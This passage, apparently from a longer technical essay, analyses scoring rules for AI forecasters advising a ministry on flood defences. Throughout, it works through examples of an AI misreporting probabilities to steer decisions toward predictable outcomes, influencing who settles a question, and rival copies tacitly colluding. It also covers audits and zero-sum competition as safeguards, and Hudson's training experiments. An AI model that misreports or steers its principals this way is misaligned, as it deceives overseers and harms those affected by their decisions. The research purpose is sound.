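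Besides this property, their safety argument assumes, among other things, that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect and that the training objective is lowest only at the probabilities implied by the data and the system's initial assumptions. They then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by multiplying two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training loss, and the other is how much training can increase that share. They argue that both should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which training does not reward, but they have not measured either in a trained system.

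The argument excludes misuse, honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power, and interactions between several predictors. It also considers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A five-point shift in one flood forecast is neither, so the bound does not apply to the ministry's barrier. The ban on rewarding consequences does still remove one reason for such a shift.

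### Influencing the verdict

A forecaster can also improve its expected score by influencing whoever settles the question. In the earlier question about "a flood", the AI gave flooded homes a 20% chance, but its best report was 35% because the official might also count flooded fields. The expected Brier penalty for that report is 0.2275. If the AI adds an explanation that convinces the official to count only homes, it can report 20% and its expected penalty falls to 0.16. That reduction is about as large as what a 26-point misreport adds to the expected penalty. The 20% is also an honest forecast of the verdict, although the AI has changed what the official counts as a flood.

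The AI can lower its expected penalty by influencing the verdict even when the probability of a "yes" starts at 50%. In an example by Della Penna, reporting 55% instead of 50% also shifts that probability to 55%, and the expected penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.2475. In general, a shift of ε from 50% lowers the expected penalty by ε², the same amount that a misreport of that size would add if the report did not affect the verdict.

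As with explanations, Della Penna recommends basing the verdict on evidence the report cannot affect, such as gauge readings. He calls this settlement factorization. Turtel and colleagues had a similar safeguard, since the system that settled their questions never received the forecasts. This separation does not prevent a forecast from changing the event itself, and an official who reads newspapers may still see a published forecast.

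If the judge is an AI, the principal can measure how well the separation works by running the same judge again with a substitute report, drawn from a distribution fixed in advance, and comparing the verdicts. Della Penna proves that the influence measured this way is within a factor of two of the lowest value that any comparison free of the report's influence could give. The test is harder to apply to people because a human official cannot forget the first report.

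The principal can also settle a random sample of questions by a procedure that takes more work but that the report can't influence. If it does this for half of the questions, the report's influence on the verdict falls by half. The principal has to choose the sample independently of the report, or the AI could misreport only on questions it expects to be left out.

Such audits give weak protection against small misreports. When a report can't affect the verdict, misreporting by *d* worsens the expected Brier score by d². By Della Penna's bound, a report that can shift the verdict's probability by one percentage point can reduce this advantage of honesty by up to 0.02, so honesty is guaranteed to score better only against misreports of more than about 14 percentage points. Auditing half the questions lowers this threshold to 10 points, and auditing 95% of them lowers it to about three.

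## Scoring competing forecasters against each other

A principal with several options can ask for a forecast for each and choose the one with the best forecast. Suppose the ministry can afford either to reinforce the district's levee or to lay sandbags. The AI believes the district has a 50% chance of staying dry with a stronger levee and a 25% chance with sandbags. If it reports these probabilities honestly, the ministry reinforces the levee, and the AI's expected logarithmic score is ln 0.5, or −0.693.

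Now suppose the AI reports 20% for the levee and still reports 25% for the sandbags. The ministry lays the sandbags and can score only the sandbag forecast, so the AI's expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or −0.562. The lie about the levee doesn't lower its score, because nobody will see whether a stronger levee would have held. By lying, the AI raises its expected score by 0.131 and halves the district's chance of staying dry.

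The probabilities and scores in this example come from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). The AI prefers sandbags only because their result is easier to predict. The AI in the petrol example announced that a shortage was certain for the same reason.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes intensive-care patients who have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If an AI reports both probabilities honestly, the patients get the extra care and the AI's expected logarithmic score is −0.500. If it claims that extra care would kill more than 90% of them, the hospital withholds the care, which raises the AI's expected score to −0.325.

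### An impossibility result for one forecaster

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score for a single forecaster can solve this problem if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast. A score is symmetric if swapping the outcome labels "dry" and "flooded" would not change it.

Under any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question, an honest forecaster's expected score is lowest when it believes the probability is 50%. If the best available action has a 50% chance of success, the forecaster therefore expects a higher score if any worse action is chosen, and it can get a worse action chosen by understating the best action's chance of success.

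An asymmetric score could avoid this by awarding extra points when the district stays dry. But the principal would then have to decide in advance how much to value every outcome that an AI's advice might bring about, which is hard.

### Taking every action some of the time

A principal can restore a single forecaster's incentive to be honest if it sometimes takes actions that look worse. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) divides the forecaster's score by the probability that the principal would choose the action it took. For example, if the ministry takes the option with the worse forecast 1% of the time, it multiplies the score by 100 on those occasions.

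The multiplication exactly offsets how rarely an option is chosen, so the forecaster's expected score is the sum of its expected scores on both options, whichever one it makes more likely to be chosen. Under the Brier score, an honest AI expects −0.25 for the levee and −0.1875 for the sandbags, or −0.4375 in total. Reporting 20% for the levee lowers the total to −0.5275, and getting the sandbags chosen no longer offsets that loss.

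Every action needs some chance of being chosen. If the ministry would never lay sandbags, two forecasters that disagreed only about what sandbags would do would expect the same score from any given report, so the same report would be best for both. Chen and colleagues prove that no score can avoid this.

A 1% chance of laying sandbags lowers the district's average chance of staying dry by only a quarter of a percentage point. But the ministry might also have to give a 1% chance to opening the floodgates above a town. Few people would open them just because a random draw selected that option, and a forecaster that expects them to back out can again lie about the floodgates without lowering its expected score. Chen and colleagues concede that such a commitment is "simply not credible" even for a manager choosing between two software developers.

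Making the bad actions rarer makes their scores larger. If an action has a one in a million chance, the principal has to multiply its score by a million, and the possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues show how to keep to a budget. If the forecaster could earn up to 1,000 euros on each action before the multiplication, and the principal can pay at most 50,000 euros, each action needs at least a 2% chance. With two actions, the ministry can then take the better one 98% of the time. With more than 50 actions, the budget is too small, because the probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

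An AI can also learn from this score only if rare actions come up in training, and an action with a one in a million chance takes about a million decisions to come up once. This matters less where bad actions do little harm, as in a simulation. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used scores of this kind to train simulated groups of agents, each holding part of the information, to choose actions together.

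### Paying for the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) instead have the forecaster recommend an action, and they score the forecaster in proportion to how much the principal values the result. If the ministry gives one point when the district stays dry and nothing otherwise, the AI's expected score is 0.5 for recommending the levee and 0.25 for recommending sandbags. It therefore recommends the levee, and the ministry never has to choose sandbags at random.

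This requires the principal to put a value on results. The principal could wait and rate only the result that occurs, which may well be easier than comparing long lists of probabilities beforehand. However, Hudson points out that the result may change what the principal values or its ability to report it. An AI that expects a flattered or frightened minister to give it more points has a reason to recommend actions that flatter or frighten the minister. Rewarding the AI for results also gives it a stake in what happens, which the designers of forecasting AIs were trying to avoid.

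### Subtracting a rival's score

A forecaster scored against a baseline can still have an interest in the decision. Chen and colleagues describe a project manager who will hire whichever of two developers has the better forecast for finishing on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%, and the manager pays her for improving on the current forecasts. She can earn something only if the manager hires A, so she pushes the forecast for B below 70%.

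She does this because the baseline is wrong about A and right about B. A rival who knew the true chances for both developers would give her nothing to exploit on either of them. Hudson's proposal is to use such a rival as the baseline. Each forecaster receives

its own score − the average score of its rivals,

where all the scores come from the same symmetric, strictly proper rule and depend only on the forecasts for the action taken. With two forecasters, one gains exactly what the other loses, so this is zero-sum scoring.

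If both forecasters advising the ministry know the true chances, steering the ministry towards sandbags raises each one's logarithmic score from −0.693 to −0.562. The difference between their scores stays at zero, so a forecaster scored on that difference no longer gains from a more predictable result.

With this incentive removed, the ministry still needs a way to choose when the forecasts differ. Under Hudson's rule, it believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The table shows the results.

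| A's forecasts (levee, sandbags) | B's forecasts (levee, sandbags) | Action taken | A's own score | B's own score | A's zero-sum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | levee | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | sandbags | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | levee | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | sandbags | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |

If both forecasters understate the levee's risk of failing, as in the second row, neither gains from the lie. B can score 0.223 by switching to the truth, which also gets the levee reinforced.

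### Why the best action wins

Hudson's proof concerns equilibria, which are sets of reports that no forecaster can improve on by changing its own report alone. A forecaster that reports honestly about every action expects a zero-sum score of at least zero, because no rival can expect to score better than an honest report. Since the scores add up to zero, every forecaster must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.

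Suppose the principal takes an inferior action because the forecasts make it look better than the best action really is. At least one forecaster must then have overstated the inferior action's value. A rival could report that value truthfully without changing the decision, because the principal would still believe the overstatement. The rival would then expect a positive score, which is impossible in equilibrium.

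If a forecaster instead understates how good the best action is, a rival could report the truth about it. The principal would believe the rival and take that action, and the rival would again expect a positive score. In equilibrium, therefore, every forecaster reports the truth about the best action, and the principal always takes it.

If a principal does not want to ignore the less favourable of two forecasts, it can average them instead, provided that it judges actions by their expected value or in some similar way. With more forecasters, averaging can fail. Suppose five forecasters under the Brier score all say that the levee has no chance of working and that sandbags have a 25% chance. If one of them instead says that the levee is certain to work and that sandbags have no chance, this only makes the two averages equal, at 20%. No single forecaster can profitably correct the others, and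 the ministry lays sandbags.

An earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024), proposes a fix in which the principal usually averages all the forecasts but occasionally leaves one out at random. But two forecasters are enough for the main result, so a principal has little reason to use more.

Hudson also proves that among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can give this guarantee whatever the principal's preferences. The principal may still add to a forecaster's score an amount that depends only on the rivals' reports, because the forecaster cannot affect it. Hudson concludes that honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers who want them have to build in the competition.

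### Forecasts for the actions not taken

The guarantee does not cover the forecasts for rejected actions. If the ministry reinforces the levee, both forecasters can say that sandbags had a 10% chance of working instead of 25%, and their scores stay the same. They have no reason to lie, but no direct reason to tell the truth either. This leaves them discretion over numbers that people may use later, for example when the ministry decides whether to buy sandbags next year.

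A rival can punish a large lie. Suppose A reports far too low a chance for the sandbags. B can get them chosen by reporting slightly more than 50%, and B scores better than A if its overstatement is a smaller error than A's understatement. Under the logarithmic score, this works if A reports less than about 8%. Under the Brier score, A is safe even if it reports 0%, because 0% is no further from the truth than B's 50%.

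The limit is tighter for actions that are nearly as good as the best one. If the sandbags really had a 45% chance, the Brier score would keep both forecasts for them between 40% and 50%.

Hudson describes two ways to get honest forecasts for other actions too. One is for the principal to always take an action the forecasters disagree about, if there is one. Any lie about any action could then be exposed, so honesty about all of them is the only equilibrium. But real forecasters never agree exactly, so even the smallest random difference could make the principal take a terrible action.

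A more practical approach is to randomise only among actions the principal finds acceptable. The ministry could lay sandbags 1% of the time and never open the floodgates. Under fairly mild conditions on how it randomises, the forecasters then have to be honest about the levee and the sandbags. The ministry also learns that the floodgates are a bad option, though not exactly how bad. With a single forecaster, it would also have had to open the floodgates with some probability.

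### Training with and without a rival

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences read the forecasts and chose an action at random, with a higher probability of choosing actions that looked better to it.

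Ordinary training treats the principal's decision as fixed, but Hudson's training procedure calculated how each change in the forecast would affect the decision and adjusted the model to raise its score through that effect as well. This makes manipulation as easy to learn as possible. Hudson also lists less direct ways manipulation could arise in practice. A model might search for the report with the best expected score, developers or markets might select models that happen to steer decisions well, or a model trained only on past events might start to exploit its influence once it has some.

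The model trained on the ordinary logarithmic score became the most accurate of all on the actions the principal took, because it had steered the principal towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from then on the principal's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse a forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping the principal away from that action.

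Hudson created a rival in two ways. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that gave identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off different parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts that competed with each other. In both cases, accuracy on the chosen action, accuracy on all actions and the principal's results kept improving.

A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for influence, which is what training on past events would do. Training with two slightly different forecasts reduced the manipulation significantly faster and further than removing the reward did, but its advantage over training against an identical copy was not statistically significant. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the more accurate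 forecaster gains when the principal takes the disputed action, which gives the model an incentive to correct a forecast it had been hiding.

The results barely changed when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, added more rivals, or let the principal choose only among the better half of the actions. They support the theory in a setting where a forecaster can influence the principal only by reporting a false probability. Hudson calls for tests in more complex environments, preferably with real data.

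### Rivals with different information

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Suppose A knows that the levee has a 50% chance and the sandbags 25%, but B believes and reports 45% and 48%. Under the Brier score, A expects to beat B by 0.05², or 0.0025, if the ministry reinforces the levee. If A instead says the levee has a 20% chance, the most favourable forecasts are B's 45% for the levee and 48% for the sandbags, so the ministry lays sandbags. A then expects to beat B by 0.23², or 0.0529. A therefore gains by steering the ministry to the action its rival understands least, as the expert did with the two developers.

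Differences in the forecasters' information also change what a forecast means. Suppose A's evidence gives sandbags a 25% chance of working, but B has a better model of the river, and the ministry will lay sandbags only if B's model favours them. If it does, their chance of working is 60%. A's sandbag forecast is scored only if the ministry lays them, so A does best to report 60%. A reader who takes this for A's view of sandbags in general will be misled.

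If two forecasters know different things, the principal could split the work between them. One recommends an action, and the principal rewards that forecaster based on the result. The other then forecasts the outcome of that action and receives an ordinary proper score. The two don't have to agree for this to work, but the principal again has to put a value on results.

Hudson acknowledges the assumption of shared knowledge and lists relaxing it as a goal for later work. Hudson is less worried about the assumption when both forecasts come from the same model, as in the experiments, where slight disagreements did not lead to dishonesty. But those disagreements came from random gaps in one network, so they only weakly test what would happen if one system reliably knew more about certain actions than its rival.

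Using copies of one model creates a different weakness, because copies make the same mistakes. If both wrongly believe that sandbags have a 60% chance, both report 60%, and nothing in the forecasts reveals the error. The ministry lays sandbags and each copy gets a score of zero.

The argument also requires each forecaster to treat its rival's report as fixed. An AI competing with its own copy might reason that the copy will report the same thing it does. It would then expect a score of zero from any report, true or false, and the competition would give it no reason to be honest. Freezing the copy during training, as Hudson did, holds the rival's report fixed during training but does not determine how a capable system will reason about its copy later.

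### Rivals that want the same thing

Zero-sum scoring removes the incentive to influence the decision that an ordinary score creates, but it leaves any other incentive in place. Suppose A wants the ministry to lay sandbags, while B is honest. A can claim that the sandbags have slightly more than a 50% chance of working, and the ministry will believe it. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for this is about 0.25², or 0.0625, so A will exaggerate whenever it values having the sandbags laid at more than that.

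If both forecasters want sandbags, they can get them without losing any score. Each reports slightly less than 25% for the levee and tells the truth about the sandbags, and both score zero. Either could gain 0.0625 by telling the truth about the levee, but it would then lose the sandbags, so neither does if each values the sandbags at more than 0.0625. They can keep this up without a secret agreement. If the levee's advantage is only five points, each needs to value the sandbags at just over 0.0025.

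If a model accidentally acquired an interest during training, two copies of it would probably share that interest. Making the forecasters more alike therefore reduces the problem of different information but worsens the problem of shared interests. A principal could use systems from different developers, which are less likely to share an interest but more likely to have different information.

Competition also gives forecasters a reason to damage each other's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen found that on forecasting platforms with relative scores, people gain by withholding information. One of Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters told them of writing fewer comments than before, especially in tournaments with prize money. Forecasters can gain even more by spreading false information. In 2017, an unknown outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead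 of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. However, a political scientist who looked into the case thought the pollsters mainly wanted attention.

The ministry can prevent this between two AIs by collecting their forecasts separately and at the same time, but then the AIs can't learn from each other.

### Actions described too coarsely

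As in the pandemic example, conditional forecasts work only if the conditions block all of the forecast's influence, and a coarse list of actions may not do so. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. The forecaster can still affect what the diner orders, for instance by predicting that the diner won't enjoy the meal, which may lead them to pick a cheaper dish.

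The sandbag forecast could also fulfil itself, if a report of 20% kept volunteers at home and a report of 60% brought them out. Two competing forecasters could then both report 20% or both report 60%, and each would score zero either way. To prevent this, the ministry would have to ask separately about "sandbags with 50 volunteers" and "sandbags with 500 volunteers".

Describing actions in finer detail quickly makes the list long, but the principal does not need a forecast for each action. It can split the list in half, ask what would happen if it chose from each half, keep the better half and repeat. With 1,024 actions, this takes ten comparisons. Hudson proves that the forecasters stay honest throughout, because they can work out which action the principal will select in later rounds. The principal can also ask a separate forecaster which action it will choose, and then compare that action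 with all the others as a group in a single round.

The shortcut works only if the forecasters can correctly predict every later round, and only for actions that someone has listed.

### Prizes for finishing first

Zero-sum scoring resembles a forecasting contest, but the usual contest gives a prize for first place, which depends only on the forecasters' ranking. A zero-sum score depends on how far a forecaster beats its rivals, so a forecaster that treats the rivals' reports as fixed and can't affect the outcome maximises its expected score by reporting honestly.

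Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the lowest Brier penalty wins. If they all report 70%, each has a one in ten chance of winning the tie-break. A forecaster that reports 71% instead wins outright if the event happens, so its chance of winning rises to 70%, while its expected penalty rises by only 0.0001. If the others copy it, it has to report a higher probability than theirs to win outright if the event happens, or a lower one to win outright if it doesn't. Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this mathematically in 2007 for a contest between two forecasters.

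Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to measure how much a forecaster can gain by misreporting. Their forecaster knew the exact probability distribution behind each of five numerical questions and competed against 30 others for a place in the top three. Chance alone would put it there about 10% of the time. It succeeded 13.5% of the time when it reported honestly and 17.3% when it misstated the spread of its distribution on two questions. When it could distort only one question, the benefit mostly disappeared once the contest had about ten questions.

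Witkowski and colleagues repaired such contests with a lottery. On a single question with *n* forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins with probability

(1 + its own score − the average score of its rivals) / n.

This turns the zero-sum score into a chance of winning. In the contest with ten forecasters, reporting 71% now lowers a forecaster's chance of winning by 0.001 percentage points instead of raising it by 60. However, even a perfect forecaster with very poor rivals wins at most 20% of the time, so luck decides most contests with one question. When there are several independent questions, the organisers hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, which makes skill matter more.

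Developers create a rank contest, even without offering a prize, when they train 30 forecasting models, test them on five questions and keep the one with the best score. This selection favours models that state more extreme probabilities than the evidence supports, even if they trained every model on a strictly proper score.
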